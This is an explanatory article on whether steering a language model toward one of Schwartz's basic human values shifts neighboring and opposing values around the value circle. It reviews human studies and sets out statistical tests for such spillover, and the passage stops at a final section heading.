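# Spillover across adjacent and opposing values when a language model is steered along one human value

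## The circle of basic values and the ways to steer a model

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed his theory of basic human values to describe what people consider important in life and how those priorities relate to each other. The theory arranges values in a circle, where neighboring values share a motive and values on opposite sides conflict. Researchers now apply it to large language models, where it implies that steering a model along one value could also affect neighboring and opposing values.

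Suppose a developer steers a model toward power, so that its answers put more weight on status and control over others. Achievement sits next to power on the circle, so the answers should also put more weight on ambition and success. They should put less weight on universalism, the concern for all people and for nature, which lies across the circle from power, even though the developer asked for neither change. The question is whether models behave this way and what follows if they do.

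*Steering* means deliberately pushing a model toward a value, by any technique. The *target value* is the one the developer means to raise or lower. *Spillover* is any change, up or down, that the push causes in another value. In *circular spillover*, the pattern in the example, the change is positive for adjacent values and falls steadily with distance around the circle until it is negative for opposing ones. A model can show a lot of spillover that is not circular. For example, if a push toward power lowered the other nine values by the same amount, their positions on the circle would not explain the spillover.

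### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Because values hold across situations, they differ from attitudes and norms, which usually concern a specific action or object. The ranking of values by importance characterizes a person. Values also differ from traits, since someone can prize creativity without being creative.

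Schwartz derives ten values from three needs he considers universal: the needs of the body, the need of people to coordinate with one another, and the need of groups to survive. The list below gives the values in the circular order from Borg and Bardi (2016), *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, so the last value is next to the first.

| Value | What it aims at | Higher-order group |
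|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
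| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often deals with | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |

The order of the values on the circle comes from what happens when people act on them. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that two values are compatible when one action can serve both, and conflict when pursuing one gets in the way of the other. Someone who works for personal success usually gains standing and authority, so achievement and power are compatible. That person also has less time for others who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Seeking novelty weakens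 old customs, so stimulation conflicts with tradition.

The four higher-order groups form two opposing pairs, self-enhancement against self-transcendence and openness to change against conservation. Some neighboring values belong to different groups. Power and security, for example, are adjacent because both protect a person against threats, so steering a model toward power should raise security as well as achievement. Self-direction and universalism are also neighbors from different groups.

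The correlations between values and any behavior that depends on them should therefore follow the order of the circle. Schwartz illustrates this with a game in which 90 people in Israel each chose how to divide money between themselves and an unidentified member of their group. Choosing the cooperative split correlated most positively with benevolence (0.38) and most negatively with power (−0.37). Going from benevolence to power by way of universalism, the correlations fell at every step, with the values in between at 0.32, 0.06, −0.08, −0.18 and −0.19. They also fell at every step in the other direction around the circle. Among people who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other combinations. These results compare different people at one moment, so they don't show whether a change in one of a person's values shifts their other values along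 the circle.

### Finer divisions of the same circle

Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, like the circle of colors, that researchers can divide as finely as they like. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into 19 values and tests this division on 6,059 people in ten countries. Most of the new values are halves or thirds of old ones. For instance, power splits into dominance over people and control of resources, and self-direction splits into thought and action. Face, the wish to protect one's public image, lies between self-enhancement and conservation, and humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence. Researchers can combine neighboring values to recover the original ten.

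Many computing studies use a list of 20 values that comes from *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022). The team wanted to label the values that written arguments appeal to, so they compared the 19 with three other well-known value lists and added nine specific items. Most of these fitted into existing categories, but being logical and having an objective view did not, so the team created "universalism: objectivity" for them. They placed it between the tolerance part of universalism and the thought part of self-direction because it combines outward-looking and free thinking. This argument from meaning is sensible, but it is weaker support than the surveys behind the other 19.

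The choice of list affects which values count as neighbors or opposites. Researchers commonly space the values evenly around the circle, as *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) does with the 19 values. Because 19 is odd, no value then has an exact opposite. With ten evenly spaced values, the exact opposite of power is universalism. With the 20 values in the order that *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses, the exact opposite of "power: dominance" is "benevolence: caring". Universalism and benevolence both belong to self-transcendence, so the broad expectation about opposites still holds. The choice of list matters more for neighbors. "Power: dominance" is now next to "power: resources", which the ten-value list counted as the same value, so a rise in "power: resources" when someone steers toward "power: dominance" is hardly a test of the theory.

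### Measuring values in people and in models

In Schwartz's first questionnaire, people rated abstract words such as "equality". His Portrait Values Questionnaire measures values more indirectly. Each item describes a person, and respondents mark how much that person is like them, on a six-step scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One item for power begins "It is important to him to be rich." The score for a value is the average over its items. The questionnaire has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items, and the longest has three items for each of the 19 values.

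Even when people answer them, these questionnaires do not always separate adjacent values cleanly. Schwartz reports that the 57-item version distinguished all 19 values in 65% of 90 samples. In the other samples it failed to distinguish at least some values, and values that a questionnaire does not distinguish will appear to rise together.

Before analyzing the ratings, researchers usually *center* them by subtracting each person's own average from all of that person's scores, because some people rate everything highly. In Schwartz's view, behavior depends on the trade-offs between values, so a value's importance relative to the person's other values is what matters, and centered scores measure this. But when a person raises only one rating, centering lowers the scores of all the other values. Suppose someone rates all ten values at 4, then raises power to 6 and changes nothing else. The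 average goes from 4 to 4.2. After centering, power has risen from 0 to 1.8, and each of the other nine has fallen from 0 to −0.2, although the person thinks no less of any of them. Because some decline elsewhere is guaranteed, only the pattern of which values decline most can be evidence about the circle.

Researchers also disagree about whether a person's average rating is noise. Borg and Bardi argue that someone who rates all values highly may really be more guided by values than other people are. They also found that centering gives a tidier circle, and they cite a review of 60 studies of values and personality in which only centered ratings showed consistently strong negative correlations. The safest way to assess spillover is to look at both centered and uncentered scores.

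A researcher can put the same questionnaire to a language model. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models all 57 items in a single conversation, asked for ratings from 1 to 6 without explanation, and centered the answers as one would for a person. Such a test measures a regular pattern in the answers. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume no experience or inner state behind that pattern, and a model's "value" here means only the pattern itself.

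Ratings are easy to collect, but they don't show whether a model that rates power as important also favors it in a concrete case, so other tests use situations. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the poster has just gotten out of debt and refused a friend a large loan. A model that gives less weight to security should put more probability on blaming the poster. Abootorabi and colleagues offer the model two answers to a question, one that expresses a value and one that is neutral, and count how often it picks the one that expresses the value.

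When the model writes freely, researchers often use a second language model, the *judge*, to decide which values the text expresses. This lets them score thousands of replies. But the judge has also learned from human writing. If it tends to label any passage about power as ambitious, its labels will show spillover to achievement that did not come from the steered model. Human checks help. Nie and colleagues had GPT-4o assign a value to each Reddit post, and two people then rated 290 of those labels, which averaged 4.10 out of 5.

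### Four ways to steer a model

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Ye and colleagues write the process as

P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ)

Here x₍<ₜ₎ is all the text so far, θ is the model's parameters (billions of numbers set during training), and f is the calculation that turns the two into a probability for every possible next token. In *pretraining*, developers adjust θ until the model predicts a vast body of text well, which yields a *base model*. Further training on instructions and human feedback turns it into an *instruction-tuned model*, the kind most people use. One can steer a model by changing the text, the parameters or the calculation.

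**Prompting** adds an instruction to the input and leaves the model itself unchanged. Rozen and colleagues introduced the form that matters most for spillover, *value anchoring*, in which the prompt tells the model to answer as a person who holds one stated value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". They took these phrases from a questionnaire other than the one used in the test, so that the model could not simply repeat the anchor when it rated the items.

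**Fine-tuning** changes a model's parameters through more training. In *supervised* fine-tuning, the developer supplies inputs and the desired outputs. Nie and colleagues trained models on survey statements, with the rating for the target value set to 1 and the ratings for all other values kept at the model's earlier answers. This lowers the target value, which reverses the expected pattern, so training against power should lower achievement and raise universalism. It also directly trains the model to keep the other values unchanged, which works against any spillover. *Preference-based* fine-tuning uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and changes the parameters to make the better answer more probable relative to the other. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO).

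**Steering vectors** act on a model's intermediate calculations. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, often several thousand. These numbers are called *activations*, and they vary with the input text, while the model's parameters stay fixed. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in that space, so moving the point in one direction makes the output more polite, for example, or more concerned with status.

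The simplest recipe for finding a direction, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of answers. Abootorabi and colleagues used 200 pairs per value, most of them to build the vector and the rest for testing, each pair containing an answer that expresses the value and a neutral one. The researcher records the activations at one layer for both sets, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = mean(a₊) − mean(a₋)

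While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations at that layer, so that a becomes a + αv, where α controls the strength. The choice of contrasting statements affects what v contains. Nie and colleagues paired statements that affirm a value with statements that oppose it, so their vector may already contain something of the opposing side of the circle. Instead of using averages, a researcher can also optimize the vector, adjusting it step by step until it makes the desired answers as probable as possible. The optimized vector need not resemble the averaged one at all, even if it moves the target value just as far.

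**Editing neurons** is the most local of the four methods. A neuron is a single unit in the network whose activation is one number. The researcher looks for neurons that respond to text about a value and then strengthens or weakens them. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.4% of a model's neurons were related to values. Editing those neurons shifted the model's scores on Schwartz's first questionnaire, while editing randomly chosen ones made no substantial difference. Even an edit to one neuron can affect more than one value, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

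## What happens in people when one value changes

The value circle can describe differences between people, where those who rate power highly also tend to rate achievement highly and universalism low. It can describe change over time, where a person whose rating of power rises over a year tends to rate achievement higher too. Or it can describe cause and effect, where pushing someone toward power changes their other values. Steering a language model is an intervention, so the causal version is the relevant one for spillover, but most of the human evidence is about differences between people.

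A pattern found across people may not hold within one person. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, for example, but a typist who speeds up makes more mistakes.

### Differences between people

Schwartz's main early test, *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), used data from 20 countries. Adjacent values tended to correlate positively, values a quarter of the circle apart weakly or not at all, and opposing values negatively or not at all. However, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* that only one of the 40 samples Schwartz examined perfectly matched the theoretical order of values around the circle.

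Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) repeated the test with the 19-value version of the theory and 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. They mapped the values so that strongly correlated ones lay close together, weighting every group equally. The 19 values fell around the map in exactly the predicted order. When they compared each group's own map with this pooled one, all 49 matched it closely on one dimension and 40 did on the other. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines matched least closely. Rozen and colleagues later used the same data as their human baseline for models.

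The theory covers only the order of the values, not the distances between them, so a developer can't use it to predict how much more achievement should rise than hedonism after a push toward power. Schwartz and Cieciuch also had trouble separating the self-enhancement values. A statistical model that treated achievement, dominance and control of resources as separate values met all their standards in only 22 of the 49 groups. A joint rise in power and achievement may therefore come partly from the questionnaire.

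### Changes within one person

Bardi and colleagues tested whether a person's values change together by measuring the same people twice in each of four studies. They followed 811 high school students in and around Germany for nine months, 129 British university students for a year, another 119 for three months, and 135 Australian adults for two years. They subtracted each person's earlier score on every value from the later one and looked at which changes went together. People who rose on one value tended to rise slightly on its neighbors and to fall on opposing values. In all four studies, the changes were arranged in roughly the same circle as the values.

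Several of the exceptions involved adjacent values. Universalism and self-direction tended to change in opposite directions. Bardi and colleagues suggest that in the short run people notice the sacrifices universalism requires more than the open-mindedness it shares with self-direction. In the three-month study, stimulation and hedonism, which are also adjacent, tended to change in opposite directions as well (a correlation of −0.26).

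All four studies measured only the relative importance of values. Three used centered scores, and the fourth had people pick the most and least important values from short lists. The opposing values may therefore have fallen only relative to the others, although Bardi and colleagues point out that centering doesn't determine which values fall.

They explain the pattern by arguing that inconsistent values are uncomfortable to live with. Suppose an employee has come to care more about both conformity and self-direction, and a superior asks for something objectionable. Complying would violate self-direction and refusing would violate conformity, and the conflict would recur until one of the two values weakened. In *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues found that incoherence in the values of children and adolescents from different cultures came before a change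 in those values, which fits this account.

None of this evidence comes from influencing one value alone. Students who start university get new freedom, new deadlines and new friends at once, and each could change a different value. The Australian adults who had gone through more major life events changed their values more overall, but the correlation was modest (0.25).

Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between- and within-person structures of value traits and value states*, looked at a much shorter timescale. They distinguished a person's general priorities from how important a value is to what the person is doing at the moment. Participants filled in a questionnaire and reported on their everyday actions for a week, and repeated this twice, five to seven weeks apart. The researchers then mapped general priorities between people and within people, and did the same for momentary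 values. All four maps partly matched the circle. Skimina and colleagues argue that momentary values within a person are the best test of the circle, which makes sense because Schwartz derives the circle from conflicts between actions.

The pattern also appears in private chats. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) collected 79 chat logs from 18 people and split them into 5,869 conversations. Google's language model Gemma 3-27B-IT rated how strongly the participant expressed each of the ten values in each conversation, or marked that there was no evidence. After the ratings were centered within each participant, the average correlation was 0.26 for adjacent values, fell to 0.09, 0.03 and −0.10 as the distance between values grew, and was −0.17 for opposing values.

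The theory predicts this steady decline, but the sample was small and young (median age 19.5). A bigger concern is that the prompt described the rater, Gemma, as a psychology assistant specialized in Schwartz's theory and had it rate all ten values together, so part of the circular pattern may come from what the model had learned about the theory. To protect privacy, no human annotators checked the ratings. Before seeing any results, participants reported how their values differed between relationships, and when they took a side, they agreed with the system 71% of the time. This partly supports the ratings but doesn't test the correlations between values.

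The correlations between neighbors also varied widely around their average. Four of the ten adjacent pairs had correlations between 0.45 and 0.61, with tradition and conformity the highest. That leaves an average of only about 0.1 for the other six.

### Experiments that push one value

Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, tested the causal claim directly. In their first experiment, 175 students at Cardiff University ranked 16 values by importance, four from each higher-order group. The experimenters then showed most of them a made-up average of their fellow students' rankings, with one group's four values at the top. The values in the other three groups had average ranks of about 10 or 11, so the feedback did not single out the opposing group as unimportant.

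Participants compared this ranking with their own, read a description of the kind of people who put those four values first, and explained why students would do so. They then ranked 16 new values. For example, someone who had read that students prize loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace ranked a list that included forgiveness, honesty, social justice and broad-mindedness. None of the new values had appeared in the feedback, so every change in the results is spillover. A control group did a memory task instead.

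The table gives the average change in rank for each group of values, with positive numbers for values that became more important. It leaves out nine participants who suspected the study's purpose.

| Group promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
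| Openness to change | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

In every condition, the promoted group of values rose by more than two places, the opposing group fell by about two, and the other two stayed within 0.4 places of the control group. With about 33 people per condition, a shift of 2.4 places works out to roughly two standard deviations, which is very large for a single laboratory session.

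Like centering, a ranking forces some values down when others rise, so the size of the fall means little. The evidence is in which values fell. If the circle played no role, a gain of 2.4 places for one group would lower each of the other three by about 0.8. Instead, nearly all of the fall was in the opposing group. Maio and colleagues make this argument and say that repeating the study with ratings would strengthen the result.

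A more serious limitation is that the feedback described the promoted values too directly. Participants in the self-transcendence condition read that people with these values care about "understanding, appreciating, tolerating, and protecting the welfare of all". Anyone who wanted to fit in with their fellow students could easily tell from this where to rank social justice and broad-mindedness. The promoted values therefore rose partly because participants were responding to that description. The fall in the opposing values is harder to explain this way.

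### Experiments with value words

The other four experiments used *priming*, in which people come across certain words during an unrelated task and the researcher then watches what they do. In each, Maio and colleagues compared the effects of words for two opposing values with those of neutral words, such as names of furniture or clothing.

In one study, 116 students unscrambled sentences and then compared themselves with the average student. Words for tradition in the sentences made them more modest and words for stimulation made them less modest when they rated themselves on negative traits, but there was no significant difference on positive traits.

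In another experiment, 58 students worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons. Those who had seen words for security reached for a new pen or a cleaning wipe earlier than those who had seen words for self-direction. A similar experiment measured how curious 60 students were about quiz questions they couldn't answer. They wanted to know more about 46% of the questions after seeing words for self-direction, 36% after neutral words and 24% after words for security. In both experiments, the two value conditions clearly differed from each other, but neither differed significantly from the neutral condition on the usual two-sided test.

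The last experiment is the most complete, because it measured a behavior for each of the two opposing values. After seeing words for achievement or benevolence, 107 participants searched for hidden words in a grid, and an experimenter then asked them to volunteer for unpaid research. Compared with neutral words, achievement words raised puzzle scores by 0.88 standard deviations and lowered the time volunteered by 0.60. Benevolence words raised the time volunteered by 0.98 and lowered puzzle scores by 0.37, though this effect fell just short of statistical significance.

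Priming research has since lost much of its credibility, as several famous findings failed to replicate. In RSA's *In search of a prime example* (2013), a blog discussion hosted by a British charity, Maio and the psychologist Tim Kasser replied that sweeping doubts about priming make little sense. Their reply is reasonable, because across experiments that expose people to words for an action or goal, the average effect on behavior is about a third of a standard deviation, and it is larger for goals that people value more. Some evidence also supports the mechanism that Maio and colleagues propose, in which value words change how people see a situation. *Priming Behavior* (2023), a meta-analysis, cites earlier work in which reading words such as "rude" and "stab" led people to judge others as more hostile.

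But the effects in the achievement and benevolence experiment are mostly much larger than a third of a standard deviation, and the pen and quiz experiments had only about 20 people per condition. Samples that small often exaggerate an effect, so there is little reason to trust the sizes even if the directions are right. None of the four experiments primed a value from elsewhere on the circle, so they can't distinguish a circular pattern from a simpler one in which activating any value reduces effort on everything else.

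These doubts don't apply to the ranking experiment, where participants openly read and wrote about the promoted values. It is also the only one of the five that measured changes in other values, so it is the main evidence for circular spillover in people.

### What this predicts for steering

If models respond as these students did, steering a model toward one value should raise the other values in the same higher-order group, lower those in the opposing group, and leave the two remaining groups roughly unchanged. This prediction is about relative importance, because the rankings and centered scores don't show whether opposing values would also fall on an uncentered scale.

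The human evidence is less clear for neighboring values that belong to different groups. Security is next to power on the circle, so a push toward power should raise it. But security is a conservation value, and conservation values as a whole hardly moved when Maio and colleagues promoted self-enhancement. That result averages four values, so it could easily hide a rise in security. For universalism and self-direction, the changes that Bardi and colleagues observed contradict what the circle predicts, so a model that showed no spillover between those two would be consistent with human behavior.

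It is also unclear how long such shifts last. Bardi and Goodwin count even a temporary change in questionnaire scores as a real change in values. The feedback method that Maio and colleagues adapted has changed the values it targets for more than six months, but they measured the other values only once, minutes after the feedback.

The shift happened within one session, so recurring conflicts at work can't explain it, though they might reorganize a person's values over months. Maio and colleagues attribute the shift to competing underlying motives. The students may also simply have known what else people who put loyalty and equality first tend to care about. A language model could learn that from text without having motives.

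## How to test for circular spillover

The circle predicts which values should rise and which should fall when a developer steers a model, but scoring real results takes a number for each value. The usual approach treats the circle as geometry. Picture a model's priorities as a point on the plane of the circle, with each value as a direction out from the center. Pushing the point a distance A toward the target value also moves it part of the way toward, or away from, every other value. For a value at an angle θ from the target, the predicted shift is

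shift = A cos θ

With ten equally spaced values, neighbors are 36° apart. If someone steers toward power and A is 1, achievement and security should each rise by 0.81, and hedonism and conformity by 0.31. Stimulation and tradition should fall by 0.31, self-direction and benevolence by 0.81, and universalism by 1.

Equal spacing is an assumption, which Yeste and Rosso describe as one reasonable choice among several. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) loosened it in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, where they fitted a wave to the ten values and let the values span between 85% and 95% of a full cycle. Statistical models can also estimate each position from the data, as *How teacher behaviour in student-teacher dyads relates to boys' and girls' mathematics anxiety* explains for a circle of teaching styles. For steering, equal spacing is a sensible default if the researcher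 chooses it before seeing the results.

### A worked example

Suppose a model rates the ten values from 1 to 6, once before and once after it is steered toward power. The changes below are invented. The last column shows each change minus the average change, which is 0.1.

| Value | Angle from power | Predicted (A = 1) | Observed change | Centered change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0° | +1.00 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
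| Achievement | 36° | +0.81 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Security | 36° | +0.81 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Hedonism | 72° | +0.31 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Conformity | 72° | +0.31 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Stimulation | 108° | −0.31 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Tradition | 108° | −0.31 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Self-direction | 144° | −0.81 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Benevolence | 144° | −0.81 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Universalism | 180° | −1.00 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The simplest score is the correlation between the predicted and observed columns. Across the nine values other than power, it is 0.91. Power has to be left out because the push was meant to raise it. If power had risen and no other value had moved, a correlation that included power would still be 0.47.

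A correlation doesn't show how large the spillover is or where it peaks, so it helps to fit a curve as well. *Cosinor-based rhythmometry*, a guide to analyzing daily biological rhythms, explains how to do this with ordinary regression when the length of the cycle is known. Psychologists who study a similar circle of interpersonal styles summarize such a curve with four numbers, which *Examining Schizotypal Personality Scales Within and Across Interpersonal Circumplex Surfaces* sets out. In the invented data, and again leaving out power, they are:

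- **Elevation**, the level around which the curve swings: +0.05. A large elevation would mean that all values rose together.
- **Amplitude**, the height of the peak above that level: 0.58. This is about half of what power itself gained.
- **Angular displacement**, the position of the peak: 16° from power, toward achievement. The theory predicts 0°, and this is less than half a step away.
- **Fit**, the share of the variation that the curve explains: 0.91. With the peak fixed at power it drops to 0.82, mostly because security rose so much less than achievement.

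Even a good score here would be weak evidence for the circle, because it comes from one target. A model that had only become more selfish would produce similar numbers, with power and achievement up and benevolence and universalism down. To distinguish circular spillover from a general rise in selfishness, the researcher also has to steer toward values that have little to do with selfishness, such as stimulation and tradition. The methods below all combine results from many targets.

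### Averaging the curves

Rozen and colleagues anchored a model on each of the 19 values in turn and recorded its scores for all 19 each time. They then shifted each set of scores around the circle so that the anchored value sat at position zero, averaged the 19 shifted curves, and compared the average with a sine wave.

Some values, usually including benevolence, get high ratings whatever the prompt. In the averaged curve, each value appears exactly once at every distance from the target, so these high ratings raise the whole curve evenly without changing its shape.

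Zacharopoulos and colleagues measured how well a sine fits by dividing the leftover variation by the total variation. In simulations with ten random numbers, this ratio fell below 0.20 less than 1% of the time. But doing better than random numbers is easy, since almost any smooth decline away from the target will look roughly like a sine.

The averaged curve can't distinguish a circle from four separate blocks. Suppose 20 values formed four blocks of five, and steering toward any value raised every value in its own block by one point, lowered every value in the opposite block by one point and left the others alone. Because targets sit at different positions within their blocks, the averaged curve would still fall in a straight line from the target to the opposite side, and a sine would fit that line closely. Plotting the curve for each target separately would reveal the blocks, because a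 target at the edge of its block would raise the values on one side of it but not those on the other.

### Comparing maps

Rozen and colleagues also used a method psychologists apply to human questionnaires. They gave each model the questionnaire 300 times for each type of prompt and calculated the correlation between each pair of values across those 300 conversations. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn the 19 × 19 table of correlations into a two-dimensional map, with strongly correlated values close together.

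A map like this has no natural orientation, so we have to line it up with a human map before comparing the two. Procrustes analysis does this by moving and rotating one map until it matches the other as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is the sum of the squared distances between each value's two positions, which is zero when the maps are identical.

Blocks appear on the map as four clumps, which the averaged curve would hide. But the map measures spillover only indirectly. When each conversation has a different anchor, two values correlate if the same anchors raise both, so the correlations reflect the effects of steering. When prompts use only names or professions, the correlations reflect whatever differences the model associates with those people.

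A map also can't show that opposing values fall. Scaling positions values by how their correlations rank, so the least correlated values end up across from each other even if their correlation is positive. In Borg and Bardi's samples of people, 76% to 100% of the uncentered correlations among the ten values were positive, and the value circle still appeared.

### Correlating observed and predicted similarity

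Another option is to compare the similarities with the theory directly, without making a map. Abootorabi and colleagues did this for steering vectors. They had one vector for each of 20 values, subtracted the average of all 20 from each, and measured the similarity of each of the 190 pairs as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The predicted similarity of two values k steps apart on the circle is cos(k × 18°).

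They then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists, which is high when the pairs that should be most similar are the most similar. The same calculation works for any table of similarities, including correlations between questionnaire answers. Using ranks makes the result less sensitive to how exactly similarity declines with distance, but it still assumes equal spacing, because the researcher has to decide that a pair two steps apart in one part of the circle should be less similar than a pair one step apart in another.

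Comparing the directions of steering vectors measures how the model represents values internally. A high correlation makes circular spillover more plausible but doesn't demonstrate it, because two vectors with similar directions could still have different effects on the model's answers when added to it.

### The transfer matrix

The most direct test is to steer toward each value in turn and measure the effect on all the others. The result is a *transfer matrix*, with a row for each value steered and a column for each value measured. In Abootorabi and colleagues' matrix, each entry is the change in how often the model picked the answer that expresses the measured value. With 20 values, the diagonal holds the 20 effects on the steered values themselves, and the other 380 entries measure spillover.

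The entries partly reflect things unrelated to the circle. Some vectors are strong and move everything, which affects a whole row. Some values are easy to raise by almost any push, which affects a whole column. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore removed the row and column averages. Writing T_res for what remains, they multiplied each entry by the predicted similarity and averaged:

TWTM = (1/380) × Σ T_res[A, B] × cos(k_AB × 18°), summed over all A ≠ B

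Here A is the value steered, B is the value measured, and k_AB is the number of steps between them. The score, called Continuous Transfer Fidelity and abbreviated TWTM, is positive when nearby values gain more than average and distant ones less. If the changes followed the cosine exactly and peaked at 10 percentage points, the score would be about 4.7 points.

TWTM grows with the size of the changes, so a stronger push gets a higher score for the same pattern. Abootorabi and colleagues added a check that ignores size. They sorted the entries by distance into ten bins, averaged each bin, and measured how consistently the averages fall with distance. With only ten averages, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate correlation is weak evidence of a pattern.

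Removing the averages also hides any rise in all values at once. Suppose steering toward power raises the other values by 6 points on average, benevolence gains an average of 4 points across all steering directions, and the average over the whole matrix is 3. If steering toward power raises benevolence by 5 points, the remaining entry is 5 − 6 − 4 + 3 = −2. This counts as a fall in benevolence, even though the model chose benevolent answers more often than before.

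Abootorabi and colleagues say that steering lifts compatible values and suppresses opposing ones. TWTM supports the claim about suppression only relative to the average. A study should also report the original changes, before the average is subtracted, because developers need them to tell whether pushing a model toward power will make it less benevolent.

The individual entries can also be noisy. Abootorabi and colleagues tested each value on only 20 questions, so one different answer changes an entry by 5 points. Averaging over hundreds of entries reduces this noise, but any single pair, such as power and security, is still hard to interpret.

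### What centering does to the scores

As the first section explained, centering causes a similar problem in questionnaires. In the worked example, centering turned the small rise in conformity into no change, and no change in stimulation into a fall. The correlation of 0.91 stays the same, because centering subtracts the same amount from every value.

Correlations across many conversations need a different baseline, because the centered scores in each conversation add up to zero. When one value is high, the others have to be low on average. For ten values that vary equally, this alone gives the 45 pairs an average correlation of −1/9, or about −0.11. With 19 values it is about −0.06. With ten values, the correlation between two opposing values should therefore be compared with −0.11 instead of zero, since −0.11 is what one would expect if the circle played no role.

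Centering can also make a real conflict look larger. In the review of 60 studies that Borg and Bardi cite, power correlates with agreeableness, the personality trait of being kind and cooperative, at −0.57 when the ratings are centered and −0.25 when they are not. Both figures are correct, but only the centered one is about relative importance.

Psychologists disagree about whether to prefer centered or uncentered scores. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* favors centered scores, because uncentered ones often failed to show that a value discourages a behavior it should conflict with. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, simulated data with known true values. Centering usually gave more accurate scores when a shared influence affected all the ratings, but less accurate ones when the values really were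 positively correlated. He concludes that no general rule is possible, which is another reason to report both.

### Shuffling the order of the values

The 190 pairs in a similarity table come from only 20 values. Each value appears in 19 pairs, so one badly estimated vector distorts 19 similarities. An ordinary significance test, like the one Abootorabi and colleagues report, treats the 190 pairs as independent and so tends to give p-values that are too small. For a correlation of 0.2, it gives a p-value of about 0.006, while the same test on 20 independent observations would give about 0.4. The right figure usually lies between the two.

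A fairer test is to keep the observed results fixed, put the 20 values in a random order around the circle, and recalculate the score. Each value keeps all of its similarities when it moves, so shuffling preserves the dependence between pairs. After 10,000 repetitions, the p-value is roughly the share of random orders that score at least as well as the theoretical order.

In the worked example, one can count all 362,880 ways to assign the nine changes to the nine values. Of these, 96 match the prediction at least as well as the observed assignment does, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003.

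A related test counts how many of the circle's predictions hold. *Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture* applies it to a circle of eight scales, which gives 288 predictions of the form "this pair should correlate more than that pair". A circle of ten values gives 800. The score is the share of predictions that hold minus the share that fail, and the p-value again comes from shuffling. The test requires only that every pair one step apart correlate more than every pair two steps apart, and so on, which is a weaker assumption than equal spacing.

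### Choosing a wrong order that is hard to beat

Yeste and Rosso show why a comparison with wrong orders is necessary. They trained a classifier to detect the 19 values in sentences and tried to improve it using the circle. In one approach, they penalized the classifier during training for assigning probability to values far from the correct one. The average distance of the errors fell from 0.134 to 0.131, but it fell further, to 0.127, when the values were in a random order, so the first reduction alone doesn't support the theory.

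The other approach left the trained classifier unchanged and adjusted its final choice of labels, favoring neighboring values and discouraging opposing ones. A combined measure of errors that conflict with the circle fell from 0.563 to 0.548 with the true order. It barely changed with a random order, or with distances based on how often values appeared together in the training data. The true order beat both alternatives in all five training runs. However, the measure uses the Schwartz circle, which gives a method built on that circle an advantage. The adjustment changed the labels of only about 2.5% of the sentences and left accuracy about the same.

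It is especially useful to compare spillover with how often values co-occur in text. If values that often appear together also rise together under steering, and their positions on the circle don't improve the prediction, learned associations are enough to explain the result.

A completely random order can be too weak a comparison, particularly with 20 values, because it separates closely related values such as "power: dominance" and "power: resources". Almost any sensible arrangement would fit better. A stricter comparison keeps the four higher-order groups together and changes only which groups face each other. Four groups fit around a circle in only three ways, so this comparison can't produce a small p-value, but the theoretical arrangement should still fit clearly better than the other two. Shuffling values within their groups then tests the finer order.

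### Judges that confuse neighboring values

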